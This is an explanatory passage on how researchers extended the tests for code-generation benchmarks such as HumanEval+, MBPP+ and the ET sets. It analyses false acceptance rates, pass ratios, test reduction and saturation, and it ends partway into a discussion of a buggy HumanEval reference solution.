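Hendrycks and colleagues reported wrong programs that passed the tests as a share of all incorrect programs (0.9% and 0.1%), while the AlphaCode team reported them as a share of all accepted programs. By the AlphaCode team's method, the APPS check gives 9 wrong programs out of 18 accepted, or 50%, which is close to the team's own figure of 60%.

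Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that their tests added less noise than most datasets contain. The error is small in percentage points, but so was GPT-Neo's score. On the tasks with two tests, wrongly accepted solutions tripled its count of solved tasks from 4 to 12.

More attempts at a task also make it more likely that a wrong program will be accepted. Hendrycks and colleagues judged GPT-Neo mainly on one program per task, while the AlphaCode team drew 10,000. Suppose that, on a hard task, a model writes a correct program once in 100,000 attempts and a wrong program that passes the tests once in 5,000. With one attempt, it will almost certainly fail. With 10,000 attempts, it has an 86% chance of at least one wrong acceptance but only a 10% chance of writing a correct program. Extra attempts therefore increase the number of hard tasks counted as solved, but many of them are counted only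 because a wrong program passed the tests.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real output. They had several models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task, then ran the programs that passed the original tests on a much longer suite. The original tests accepted more wrong programs on tasks that needed more attempts, and more from weaker models. For some weaker models, there were so many wrong acceptances that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a strong model.

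The two rates are linked by the model's ability. If a share c of a model's programs is correct, and the tests accept a share f of the incorrect ones and all of the correct ones, then:

share of accepted programs that are wrong = f(1 − c) / (c + f(1 − c))

On the two-test tasks, c was 4/890 and f was 8/886, so two thirds of the accepted programs were wrong. If a model got half of these tasks right and f stayed the same, only 0.9% of its accepted programs would be wrong. In practice f would probably rise, because a strong model's mistakes are subtler than GPT-Neo's and harder for two tests to catch. The 60% for APPS and the 30% for HumanEval therefore can't be assumed to hold for a different model or a different number of attempts.

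The share of accepted programs that are wrong indicates how far to trust a program that has passed, and how much of a published score comes from correct programs. Comparing how well two suites catch mistakes requires a different rate, the share of incorrect programs that each suite accepts, measured on the same programs. Later work on test suites mostly uses this second rate, sometimes in the form of its complement. *AetherCode* (2025), for example, reports the share of incorrect programs that the tests reject and calls it the true negative rate.

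*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) makes such a comparison on 257 problems, each with a fixed set of programs already labelled correct or incorrect. The original tests accepted 8.27% of the incorrect programs on average, and adding generated tests cut this to 2.11%. The programs were the same before and after, so the whole improvement came from the tests. The AlphaCode audit could not isolate the effect of the tests in this way. However, the generated tests also lowered the pass rate of the correct programs on 134 of the problems.

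In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests for the CodeContests problems and compared them with the original ones in this way, on about 11 million human submissions. The new tests rejected 90.89% of the incorrect programs on average. The original tests rejected fewer, so they accepted more than 9% of the incorrect programs. This is compatible with the AlphaCode team's 4%, which is a share of accepted programs, not of incorrect ones. The two figures also describe different problems. Nearly all CodeContests problems are training problems, which have fewer than half as many generated tests as the validation problems and never went through the filter.

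## January 2023: CodeScore, inferred input types and recorded outputs

The CodeContests method needs 30 correct programs for each problem. Contest sites have plenty, but HumanEval and MBPP come with a single reference solution per task. In January 2023, Dong and colleagues extended the tests in both benchmarks, and in APPS, using only the reference solution. They needed the tests to train CodeScore, a model that predicts what share of the tests a program would pass. They meant it to replace measures like BLEU, which, in their example, scored a broken bubble sort higher than a working one.

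### The recipe

Dong and colleagues made new test cases in three steps:

1. Infer the types of the inputs from the existing tests.
2. Enumerate inputs of those types, within the limits set by the task.
3. Run the reference solution on each input and record what it returns as the expected output.

HumanEval's problem 58, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists, is an example. Three of its four original tests supply two lists of integers. The fourth has an empty second list, which doesn't show what type of element the list may contain, so the input type, "two lists of integers", has to be inferred from several tests.

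One input of this type is the pair of lists [1, 8] and [8, 5, 1]. The reference solution returns [1, 8], which becomes the expected output. ChatGPT's faulty program returns [8, 1] and fails the new test.

This method takes little effort, since nobody has to work out an answer by hand or find a second correct program. But the suite cannot reveal mistakes in the reference solution, because any wrong answer the reference gives becomes the expected output. Later researchers found that some references did have such bugs.

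Enumeration starts from the input type alone, whereas the mutation used for CodeContests starts from a valid input. Enumeration can therefore produce inputs very unlike the original ones, but these may also break the task's rules.

### What a type leaves out

Many tasks accept only some values of their input type. In the CodeContests problem about remainders, for example, the input has type "integer" but must be a prime number of at least 5.

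Types also don't specify whether a list is sorted. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by checking the middle element and then continuing in the half where the number must be. If a reference solution uses binary search to look for 5 in the unsorted list 5, 1, 3, it checks the middle element, 1, moves right, finds only 3, and reports that 5 is missing. The recipe would record this as the expected output. A program that checks every element would find the 5 and fail the test, even though it is correct for every list the task allows.

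Empty lists cause a similar problem in a task that asks for the largest element. There is no right answer, so the result depends on the reference solution. If the reference starts from the first element, it crashes and there is no output to record. If it starts from 0 and looks for anything larger, it returns 0, and every other program must also return 0 to pass.

Strings can have structure that their type doesn't show. In HumanEval's problem 1, the function takes a string of balanced parentheses and separates the groups. Of the 256 possible strings of eight parentheses, only 14 are balanced. The reference solution doesn't raise an error on unbalanced strings. Given `())`, it returns the single group `()` and ignores the last parenthesis. A program that raised an error would fail a test with this input and recorded output, even though the problem statement rules out unbalanced input.

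The arguments also often depend on each other. In many contest problems, the input begins with a count, followed by that many numbers. If a generator picks the count and the numbers separately, it may produce a count of 3 and a list of five numbers. One correct program might read only the first three numbers while another reads the whole line, so they could give different answers.

Choosing arguments independently can also produce inputs that are allowed but useless. In MBPP's Task 11, a program that removes every occurrence of the given character, instead of just the first and last, fails only when the string contains that character at least three times. If a generator picks five letters at random for the string and another for the character, such a string comes up about once in 1,900 tests. A suite of 100 tests generated this way would have about a 5% chance of catching the mistake.

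An inferred type may also be too narrow. If the lists in a task's three MBPP tests contain only positive integers, there is no reason to try a fraction or a negative number, even if the task statement allows them. The new tests then leave out the same kinds of input as the old ones.

### How the inputs were chosen

The second step is supposed to keep inputs within the task's limits, but those limits are usually given in the English task statement, if they are given at all. Dong and colleagues don't explain how they turned such statements into rules for thousands of tasks. They also don't give the ranges of the numbers or the lengths of the lists, or say whether they generated inputs in order or at random.

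These choices can determine whether a suite catches a bug. Suppose someone creates 100 new tests for problem 58 by listing possible inputs in order, starting with the shortest lists and smallest numbers. There are 13 lists of at most two numbers that use only 0, 1 and 2, and they form 169 pairs, so none of the 100 tests would include the number 3. ChatGPT's program always returns the numbers from 0 to 7 in the right order, so it would pass all 100.

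Picking at random from a wide range has the opposite problem. If each list contains three different numbers between 0 and 99, the two lists share no numbers in 91% of tests and at most one in 99.8%. With at most one shared number, the order can't be wrong. About 83% of such suites would contain no test with two or more shared numbers, so they could not catch the mistake.

With numbers between 0 and 15, however, two random lists of three share at least two numbers in about 7% of tests. ChatGPT's program fails enough of these tests that a suite of 100 tests would catch it more than 80% of the time. All three procedures produce two lists of integers and fit the description in the CodeScore paper.

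### From three tests to a hundred

The average number of tests per task rose from 13 to 181 for APPS, from 3 to 102 for MBPP and from 8 to 108 for HumanEval. The original APPS figure of 13 is an average over all 10,000 tasks. The tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues set aside for testing models have about 21 tests each, so the training tasks must have only about 5.

Dong and colleagues call the resulting datasets APPS-Eval, MBPP-Eval and HE-Eval. They contain the tests and programs that language models wrote for the tasks, and each program is labelled with its pass ratio. Other researchers mostly know the tests as HumanEval-ET and MBPP-ET, where ET stands for extended test cases.

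The CodeScore paper, by Dong and colleagues, never uses the names HumanEval-ET, MBPP-ET and APPS-ET, but a 2025 survey, *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, credits those sets to them. The survey also says the tests were extended to more than 100 per task on average "according to the reference code". The three benchmarks, the sizes and the method all match CodeScore, so the ET sets are almost certainly the tests from that paper.

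*ClarifyGPT* (2023), which presents a system that asks the user about unclear requirements before it writes code, used HumanEval-ET and MBPP-ET in October 2023. Two years later, *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* (2025) evaluated its prompting method on six benchmarks, including both sets. Around January 2026, smallan13 included a copy of MBPP-ET in *DebateCoder*, a Hugging Face repository for code generation by several cooperating models, and also uploaded HumanEval-ET there.

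Both *ClarifyGPT* and *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* praise the sets for their many edge cases (unusual inputs such as empty lists or extreme values). Enumeration will probably produce some of these, but none of the recipe's three steps is designed to find them, so a task's hundred tests can easily all use ordinary inputs.

The copy of HumanEval-ET in DebateCoder takes up 1.32 megabytes. If it contains 108 tests for each of the 164 tasks, each test averages at most about 75 characters, including the function's name and the expected output. Most of the inputs must then be short, so the set would rarely expose a program that is correct but slow. This was also the main weakness of the generated tests in CodeContests.

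### Two scores that barely resemble each other

Dong and colleagues report both the average pass ratio and pass@1 on the extended tests, and the average pass ratio on the original tests for comparison:

| Dataset | Average pass ratio, original tests | Average pass ratio, extended tests | Pass@1, extended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS-Eval, test split | 0.0978 | 0.1790 | 0.0011 |
| MBPP-Eval | 0.2670 | 0.2890 | 0.0760 |
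| HE-Eval | 0.5994 | 0.3695 | 0.1591 |

The paper gives 8 original tests per task for both HumanEval and MBPP. MBPP has 3, so its figure is probably a mistake.

On APPS-Eval, the programs passed 18% of the extended tests on average, but only about one in 900 passed all of them. Those few programs account for less than 1% of the average pass ratio, and the rest is partial credit for programs that failed at least one test. Programs that passed every test account for about 26% of the average on MBPP-Eval and 43% on HE-Eval.

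The difference in difficulty between benchmarks also depends on the score used. The programs' average pass ratio was about twice as high on HE-Eval as on APPS-Eval, while their pass@1 was about 145 times as high. The gap in average pass ratio is much smaller because failing programs passed a similar share of the tests on each benchmark. If both scores weight the programs equally, a program that failed at least one test still passed an average of 18% of the tests on APPS-Eval, 23% on MBPP-Eval and 25% on HE-Eval.

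### What happens when tests are added

When the test suites grew, the average pass ratio fell sharply on HumanEval but nearly doubled on APPS. If the extended suites kept the original tests, Pass@1 could not have risen on either dataset.

A program's new pass ratio is a weighted mean of its results on the old and new tests. If it passes a share r of t old tests and a share q of s new ones, then:

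new pass ratio = (t × r + s × q) / (t + s)

The ratio rises whenever q is larger than r, meaning that the program passes a larger share of the new tests than of the old ones. This can happen even if the program fails one of the new tests and therefore fails under the strict rule.

The original tests have little effect on the extended suites' pass ratios because they make up only about 7% of the tests for APPS and HumanEval and 3% for MBPP. If every task had the average number of tests, the formula would imply that the programs passed about 35% of the new HumanEval tests and 60% of the original ones. On APPS, they would have passed about 19% of the new tests and 10% of the original ones.

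The scores may have moved in opposite directions because the original tests differ. Some of HumanEval's repeat the worked examples from the prompt, so the prompt already contains the answers. Those in APPS come largely from contests, whose organisers try to make wrong programs fail, and a list of inputs of the right type isn't designed to do that. But the fall on HumanEval may also be partly due to inputs that the task forbids or to wrong expected outputs, since both would make good programs fail, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

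A rise in the average pass ratio therefore doesn't mean that a suite has become more lenient or that the models have improved. The extended APPS suites must have rejected at least as many programs as the original ones, yet the average rose from 0.0978 to 0.1790.

### One program, many pass ratios

The pass ratio can change a great deal depending on which inputs are chosen, even when every input is allowed and every expected output is right. If both lists in a test for problem 58 contain the same two distinct integers, the correct answer is those integers in ascending order. ChatGPT's program instead returns them in order of slot, which is each number's remainder after division by eight.

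There are 28 such pairs of numbers between 0 and 7. Each number goes in the slot with its own value, so the program gets all 28 right and has a pass ratio of 1.

The numbers from 0 to 15 form 120 pairs. In eight of them, such as 3 and 11, both numbers map to the same slot, and their order depends on where CPython puts the second number, so it is simplest to leave these pairs out. In 56 of the remaining 112 pairs, both numbers are below 8 or both are at least 8, and the program gets all of these right. It gets only 28 of the other 56 right, where one number is below 8 and the other is at least 8. For example, it returns 5 and 9 as 9, 5, because 9 goes in slot 1. In total it passes 84 of 112 tests, a pass ratio of 0.75.

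The ratio keeps falling as the range grows. If the numbers go from 0 to 8m − 1, and pairs that share a slot are again left out, the pass ratio is:

(m + 1) / (2m)

This is 1 for m = 1 and 0.75 for m = 2, as above. It falls to 0.67 for numbers up to 23 and 0.54 for numbers up to 103, approaching one half.

The program does worse on longer lists. If the lists share three numbers from a very wide range, all in different slots, the six possible orders are about equally likely and the program passes about 1 in 6 tests. With four shared numbers, it passes about 1 in 24. But if most of the tests use lists with nothing in common, its pass ratio is close to 1, so the score for the same mistake depends heavily on which lists the tests use.

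Using the same tests for every program doesn't remove the problem, because the inputs can also determine which of two wrong programs scores higher. A second program might sort correctly but ignore the number 0, an easy mistake in Python because 0 counts as false in a condition. It would fail 7 of the 28 tests with numbers up to 7, giving it a pass ratio of 0.75, while ChatGPT's program has 1. With numbers up to 15, the ranking reverses, even though all the tests in both sets are correct. The second program would fail 14 of the 112 tests and have a pass ratio of 0.875, while ChatGPT's program has 0.75.

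The two scores differ mainly in how they depend on the suite's inputs. A pass ratio estimates how likely a program is to be right on an input chosen in the same way as the suite's inputs. This is useful if those inputs resemble the ones in real use, but enumerating inputs by type doesn't ensure that they do. Pass@1 also depends on the inputs, since ChatGPT's program passes if every number is below 8. But the program fails once the suite includes a test with 5 and 9 as common elements, however many easier tests are added.

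### A model that predicts the pass ratio

CodeScore is meant to predict a program's pass ratio without running it. Its input is the generated code along with the task description, the reference solution or both. Dong and colleagues trained it on programs whose pass ratios they had measured with the extended tests. They also trained it to predict whether a program would run at all.

The main reason given for using CodeScore instead of running programs is that running them requires tests, installed libraries and time. CodeScore took about a thousandth of the time, and it also avoids the risks of executing unknown code.

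More tests are also useful for training. With three tests, a program's pass ratio can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, while with 102 tests it can take 103 values, so the model can learn from much smaller differences between programs. But some of this extra detail reflects the mix of inputs in the suite. A program that mishandles only empty lists will get a different label depending on whether the suite has one empty list or thirty.

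The predictions correlated strongly with the measured pass ratios, but only moderately with pass@1 when Dong and colleagues converted each prediction to a pass or fail. This is unsurprising, since a single wrong character can make a correct program fail, and a model that only reads the code may miss it.

The correlation with pass ratios shows how well CodeScore predicts results on the extended tests. It isn't independent evidence that CodeScore can identify correct code, because the same kind of tests produced both the training labels and the pass ratios used to evaluate it. ChatGPT's program for problem 58 would be labelled 1 if the enumeration stopped at 7, and about 0.75 if the tests were the pairs up to 15. The program's text doesn't indicate which label applies, so at best CodeScore learns patterns in how the test inputs were chosen.

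Dong and colleagues also asked people to rate how well different measures judged 100 samples of code. The pass ratio averaged 4.6 out of 5. The number of samples isn't a serious weakness, because even the widest possible spread of ratings around that mean would give a standard error of only about 0.14 if the samples were independent.

The rating is reasonable evidence that people accept the pass ratio as a grade for code, and therefore that it was a sensible target for CodeScore. It is weaker evidence about partial credit, because raters would easily agree with a score of 1 for a correct program and 0 for one that doesn't run. If the sample had many such programs, the pass ratio would get a high rating even if it ranked the rest badly. Testing whether a program that scores 0.75 is really better than one that scores 0.5 would require raters to compare programs that fail in different ways.

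## May 2023: EvalPlus and mutation guided by data types

Liu and colleagues, who had spotted ChatGPT's mistake in problem 58, built EvalPlus to find such mistakes automatically. They released it in May 2023 and used it to extend HumanEval into HumanEval+. As in CodeScore, a single reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The main difference is that EvalPlus makes small changes to inputs that suit the task, whereas Dong and colleagues enumerated values of the right type. For about half of the tasks, EvalPlus also checks the changed inputs against written rules about what the task allows.

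### From thirty inputs to a thousand

ChatGPT wrote the starting inputs, or *seeds*. Liu and colleagues gave it the task's reference solution, a random sample of the existing test inputs, and an instruction to write interesting new ones. Three versions of this prompt produced about 30 seeds per task. In their NeurIPS slides, they also include the original test inputs among the seeds.

A language model is useful here because it can follow rules that a data type doesn't express. If a task accepts only palindromes, random strings will rarely qualify, but ChatGPT can simply write some palindromes. It was too slow and expensive to write all the inputs, however, so a cheaper program produced the rest by *type-aware mutation*. It repeats three steps:

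1. Pick an input from the pool at random.
2. Make a small change that suits the input's data type.
3. If the task allows the result, add it to the pool, where it may later be picked and changed again.

The target was 1,000 new inputs per task within an hour. The second step follows these rules:

| Data type | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Add or subtract 1 | 8 becomes 9 |
| True or false | Choose either at random | True becomes False |
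| None (Python's empty value) | No change | None |
| String | Remove a part, repeat a part, or replace a part with a mutated version | "hello" becomes "hellollo" |
| List | Remove or repeat an element, or insert or substitute a mutated version of one | [3, 2] becomes [3, 2, 4] |
| Tuple or set | Treat it as a list, then convert it back | (3, 2) becomes (3, 1) |
| Dictionary (values stored under keys) | Remove an entry, mutate its value, or insert an entry with a mutated key and value | {"a": 1} becomes {"a": 2} |

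The rules call one another when one value contains others. In the dictionary {"a": [1, 2]}, for example, the value stored under "a" is a list. The dictionary rule may apply the list rule to that list, and the list rule may then apply the number rule to the 2, giving {"a": [1, 3]}. The result is still a dictionary that contains a list of numbers. Flipping a random bit, as the CodeContests method did, could have turned a digit into a non-digit character.

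EvalPlus also collects fragments of earlier inputs and reuses them in new inputs. This helps when a task accepts only certain values. In HumanEval's problem 19, the input is a string of number words from "zero" to "nine". Removing part of "three" may leave "thee", which is invalid, but replacing "three" with "five" from another input gives a valid string.

The mutants stay close to their seeds. If every input in the pool is equally likely to be picked, and the pool grows from 30 inputs to 1,030, the average mutant is about 3.6 changes away from a seed. Number mutation alone will therefore hardly ever turn a 5 into a 50. Any large numbers, long lists or unusual combinations in the suite come mainly from ChatGPT or the original tests.

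### Contracts and time limits

A small change can produce an input that the task forbids. For example, subtracting 1 from 1 gives 0, which is invalid for a task that accepts only positive numbers. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote *contracts* for 83 of the 164 tasks. A contract is a condition in code that every valid input must satisfy, such as `assert n > 0`, which stops the program if n is zero or negative. EvalPlus discards any seed or mutant that violates its task's contract. Liu and colleagues suggest that contracts could also go into the prompt to clarify a vague task description for the model under test.

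Contracts solve much of the problem with Dong and colleagues' recipe, in which the data type alone didn't show which inputs a task allows, but somebody has to write each contract correctly. Contracts can also leave mutation unable to produce any valid inputs. In the CodeContests problem that accepts only primes of at least 5, adding or subtracting 1 always gives an even number, so a contract would reject every mutant, and all the valid inputs would have to come from ChatGPT or the original tests.

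EvalPlus then runs both the reference solution and the generated program on each input and compares their outputs, which testers call *differential testing*. The outputs must match exactly, except that fractions may differ by up to a millionth, or by the tolerance that HumanEval specifies. A mistake in the reference would make this comparison unfair, so after finding 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all of them.

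EvalPlus also needed a different time limit. HumanEval's default was three seconds for a whole suite, which would leave about 4 milliseconds per test in a suite of 764. EvalPlus instead limits each test case to 0.2 seconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer.

Even this depends on the machine. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, a copy of the tool's release notes, shows that the first limits were 0.05 seconds and twice the reference's time. The developers relaxed them because programs were failing for running too slowly on weak machines, and a later release raised the minimum to 0.5 seconds.

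### Two mutations that expose the fault in problem 58

Liu and colleagues used the input 6, 8, 1 for both lists to show that ChatGPT's program for problem 58 was wrong. The program returns 8, 1, 6 because those numbers go in slots 0, 1 and 6 of the set, respectively. The paper doesn't record which mutations, if any, led to this input, but applying the mutation rules just twice to an original test can produce an input that exposes the fault.

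The first original test has 5, 7, 1, 5, 9, 653, 121 as its second list. The mutations below change only the first list:

| Change | First list | Correct output | ChatGPT's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 4, 3, 34, 653, 2, 5 | 1, 5, 653 | 1, 5, 653 |
| Insert 5 + 1 | 1, 4, 3, 34, 653, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 5, 653 | 1, 5, 653 |
| Replace the 6 with 6 + 1 | 1, 4, 3, 34, 653, 2, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7, 653 | 1, 5, 653, 7 |

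The first mutation doesn't expose the bug by itself, because 6 isn't in the second list. But the resulting input is valid, so it goes into the pool, and the second mutation can build on it. The number 7 is in both lists and goes in slot 7, after 653, which CPython again puts in slot 6. The program's output is now out of order, so the program fails the new test.

Reusing a fragment can do the same in one step, for example by copying the 8 from the first list of the second original test into that test's second list.

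Starting from sensible inputs makes such tests much more likely than drawing lists at random does, because the original lists already overlap and usually still overlap after a small change.

### What happened to the scores

HumanEval+ averages 764.1 tests per task, about 80 times the 9.6 that Liu and colleagues counted in HumanEval. Their average for HumanEval is higher than the usual 7.7 because four tasks compare the program with a reference on more than 100 random inputs. Half of the tasks in HumanEval+ have more than 982 tests, but one has only 12.

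Liu and colleagues tested 26 models. For most of them, they used *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the likeliest continuation and so writes one fixed program per task, and also drew 200 programs per task at each of four temperatures. The temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is. These were the results for the four strongest models, as pass@1 in percent:

| Model | Greedy: HumanEval | Greedy: HumanEval+ | 200 programs: HumanEval | 200 programs: HumanEval+ |
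|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 | 61.6 | 54.5 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 62.5 |

GPT-4, the best model of the time, dropped from 145 solved tasks to 125, and ChatGPT dropped from 120 to 104. If the new tests are right, about one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that HumanEval had accepted were wrong.

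The slides give a few reasons. Some programs mishandled conditions in a task about valid dates, some lost the order of a list, as in problem 58, and some computed Fibonacci-like sequences by slow recursion. In the simplest recursive program for Fibonacci numbers, adding 1 to the input multiplies the work by about 1.6, so even a few such increases can push a slow program over the time limit.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that two open models, Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, overtook ChatGPT on HumanEval+, although neither had beaten it on HumanEval. This is true of the greedy results, but WizardCoder's lead is two tasks out of 164, which could easily be chance. In the results from 200 programs per task, WizardCoder is eight points behind ChatGPT on HumanEval+, and Phind-CodeLlama is already ahead of ChatGPT on HumanEval.

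The second comparison isn't quite fair either, because it uses the open models' results at their best temperature, while ChatGPT ran only at 0.8, which is usually too high for the best pass@1. There is fairly good evidence that Phind-CodeLlama was better than ChatGPT on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that longer suites revealed a ranking that shorter ones had hidden.

The effect of the new tests also depends on the number of attempts. For StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, the new tests lowered pass@1 by 4.4 points and pass@100 by 8.8. For ChatGPT, they lowered pass@1 by 6.9 points but pass@100 by only 2.9. With 100 attempts, StarCoder more often wrote only wrong programs, while ChatGPT usually wrote at least one correct program and so still solved the task after the tests rejected its wrong ones.

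### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on a share *e* of all inputs, and the test inputs are independent random draws from them. It passes one test with probability 1 − e, and all n tests with probability:

(1 − e)ⁿ

| Share of inputs the program gets wrong | Passes 8 tests | Passes 764 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | practically never |
| 1% | 92% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 47% |

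Eight tests will catch a program that fails on most inputs, but they will usually miss one that fails on 1% of them. A suite of 764 tests will almost always catch the 1% program, but a program that fails on 0.1% of inputs will still pass nearly half the time.

The same formula gives a limit on how wrong a program can be after it passes everything. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) ≈ −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so:

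e ≈ 3/n

A program that is wrong on more than 3/n of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing n tests. This bound is about 0.4% for 764 tests and 38% for 8 tests, though the approximation is rough for so few tests and the exact figure is 31%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 tests.

As in the AlphaCode team's audit, the share of accepted programs that are wrong on less than 0.4% of inputs depends partly on how many of the model's programs are correct, so this bound doesn't mean that the share is 95%.

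Strictly, the bound doesn't apply to HumanEval+, because mutated inputs are neither independent nor random. Mutants of the same seed often give the same result. If the two lists in a seed for problem 58 have nothing in common, the lists in most of its mutants will share at most one number, and those mutants can't reveal a wrong order. In the extreme case, a program passes either all the mutants of a seed or none of them. A suite grown from 30 seeds would then be equivalent to only 30 tests, and a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs would pass with a probability of 74% instead of 0.05%. For a real task, the probability is probably between these figures.

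Because the test inputs are not chosen at random, they can be more or less likely to expose a bug than random inputs would be. Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for corner cases, so the tests will probably catch a program that fails only on empty lists, even if empty lists are very rare among all possible inputs. The tests may miss a program that fails only on numbers above a million. The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, from ChatGPT's corner cases and their mutants, and the inputs a program receives in actual use are not drawn that way.

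### Sixteen tests instead of 764

If many tests give the same result, most of them should be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version, HumanEval+-mini, which has an average of 16.1 tests per task, including the original ones. They drew up a list of things that the full suite achieves, then looked for a small set of tests that achieves them all. The list had three parts:

- **Branches.** A branch is one of the ways a program can continue at a decision such as an `if`. If some test makes the program take a branch, the reduced suite must contain a test that does so too.
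- **Program mutants.** A program mutant is a copy of the reference solution with one deliberate bug, such as `<` changed to `≤`. The reduced suite must kill every mutant that the full suite kills.
- **Model programs.** The reduced suite must also kill every wrong program by other language models that the full suite kills.

Choosing the smallest such set is the *set cover* problem, which is hard to solve exactly, so they used a greedy method. It picks the test that covers the most items on the list, crosses those items off, and repeats this with the remaining items. If test A covers items 1, 2 and 3, test B covers 3 and 4, and test C covers 4 and 5, the method picks A, then C, and drops B.

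For a fair trial, they left out each model's own programs when building the suite used to judge that model. GPT-4's results show how much each part contributes:

| Tests kept | Tests per task | GPT-4's pass@1 | Of the 20 extra programs the full suite rejects, number rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 |
| Original plus branches | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Original plus program mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
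| Original plus model programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| Original plus all three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 |

Six or seven well-chosen new tests per task therefore catch most of the wrong programs that more than 750 catch. The method could choose them only because all the tests had already been run on many wrong programs, and six or seven random tests would catch far fewer.

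Branch coverage is a weak guide for choosing tests. The reference solution for problem 58 has one decision, whether two elements are equal, and the original tests already cover both outcomes. Branch coverage therefore requires no more tests, and ChatGPT's mistake would go unnoticed. Real mistakes by other models are a better guide, since models often fail on the same inputs.

This also makes the reduced suite less reliable for stronger models. Of the 19 models in the trial, 14 scored the same on the reduced suite as on the full one. The largest differences were for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which each had three programs that passed the reduced suite but failed the full one. They were the best models in the trial, so they were the most likely to make mistakes that no other model had made. A reduced suite built from the mistakes of 2023 models would probably accept too many incorrect programs from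 a 2026 model.

The suite is 47 times smaller, but the gain in speed is more modest, at 23% or more according to EvalPlus's documentation. The runner normally stops at the first failure, so even with the full suite it skips most of the tests on wrong programs.

Reduction can also change a pass ratio drastically while leaving pass@1 almost unchanged. Suppose a program fails 10 of 764 tests, all for the same reason, so its pass ratio is 0.987. If the reduced suite has 16 tests and includes one of those ten, the pass ratio falls to 0.938. For a program that fails 700 tests for one reason, the pass ratio would rise instead, possibly by much more. Pass@1 is 0 for both programs, before and after reduction.

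### MBPP+ and the scores in 2026

The EvalPlus developers later did the same for MBPP. They started from 427 tasks that Austin and colleagues had checked by hand and kept 399 after removing ill-formed ones. According to Ecosyste.ms, MBPP+ raised the average number of tests per task from 3.1 to 108.5. In early results published by EvalPlus, GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 83.5% on the original tests to 70.7% on the extended ones, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 82.5% to 69.7%.

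In April 2024, the EvalPlus developers removed another 21 tasks from MBPP+, mostly because the original MBPP tests were wrong, and told users to expect scores about four points higher. Removing the tasks is enough to cause a rise of that size, since a model that solved 279 of 399 tasks and none of the 21 goes from 69.9% to 73.8% with the same code. MBPP+ scores can therefore be compared fairly only if they come from the same version.

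By 2026, the best scores were close to the maximum. In April, Wizwand, a site that collects published results, listed top scores of 95.12% on HumanEval+ (156 of 164 tasks) and 97.88% on MBPP+ (370 of 378), which left eight tasks unsolved on each. Wizwand's *Code Generation on HumanEval+ (SR, LLM%)* (2026) lists a result from May in which large models averaged 98.8% and small ones 91.9%. LLM Stats, a similar site, listed a top score of 92.9% in June, for Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning, but it covered just ten models.

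Scores this high can no longer separate the leading models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of 39 models, treats 90% as the level above which a benchmark stops distinguishing between models. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but the small number of tasks supports the same conclusion. A score of 95% on 164 tasks has a standard error of about 1.7 points, or nearly three tasks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) similarly compares the gaps between top models with the uncertainty in their scores to classify benchmarks as saturated. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it found the top models within one point of each other, well below the uncertainty of 3.4 points.

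HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are still useful for weaker models. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) used them in October to study the effects of combining the parameters of several models into one. Its 7-billion-parameter base model scored 62.8% on HumanEval and 57.9% on HumanEval+, and 69.8% on MBPP and 59.5% on MBPP+. Several methods of combining models produced models that wrote rows of zeros or empty code and solved at most one task. Those failures would be obvious with far fewer than 764 tests, but the extended suites also showed smaller differences. A model specialised in coding beat one specialised in mathematics by 60.6% to 52.9% on MBPP+, but trailed it by 60.4% to 63.4% on HumanEval+, a gap of five tasks.

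Other researchers use the suites to measure the effect of a change to a single model. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varied the wording of prompts and compared pass@1 on HumanEval+. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a training method on both extended suites. The suites can measure such effects as long as the model's score is well below the maximum.

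A model may also score high because it saw the tasks, reference solutions and extended tests in training, since all of them are public. The EvalPlus leaderboard includes a warning about this but leaves prevention to the companies that build the models. Adding more tests doesn't solve the problem, because a model that has memorised a correct solution will pass all of them.

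## 2023 to 2025: wrong references, forbidden inputs and unfair comparisons

The expected outputs in the CodeContests, CodeScore and EvalPlus suites come from existing programs. If such a program gives the wrong output for an input, the resulting test rejects correct programs. A test can also reject correct programs if the task doesn't allow its input, if the comparison accepts only one of several right answers, or if the task statement doesn't determine the answer.

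### The reference that rejects New Year's Eve

HumanEval's problem 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid, with the month first, then the day and the year. The reference solution returns False if any of several conditions is true. This is the condition for months with 30 days:

`month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

In Python, `and` binds tighter than `or`, just as multiplication binds tighter than addition, so the condition means:

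`(month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1) or day > 30`

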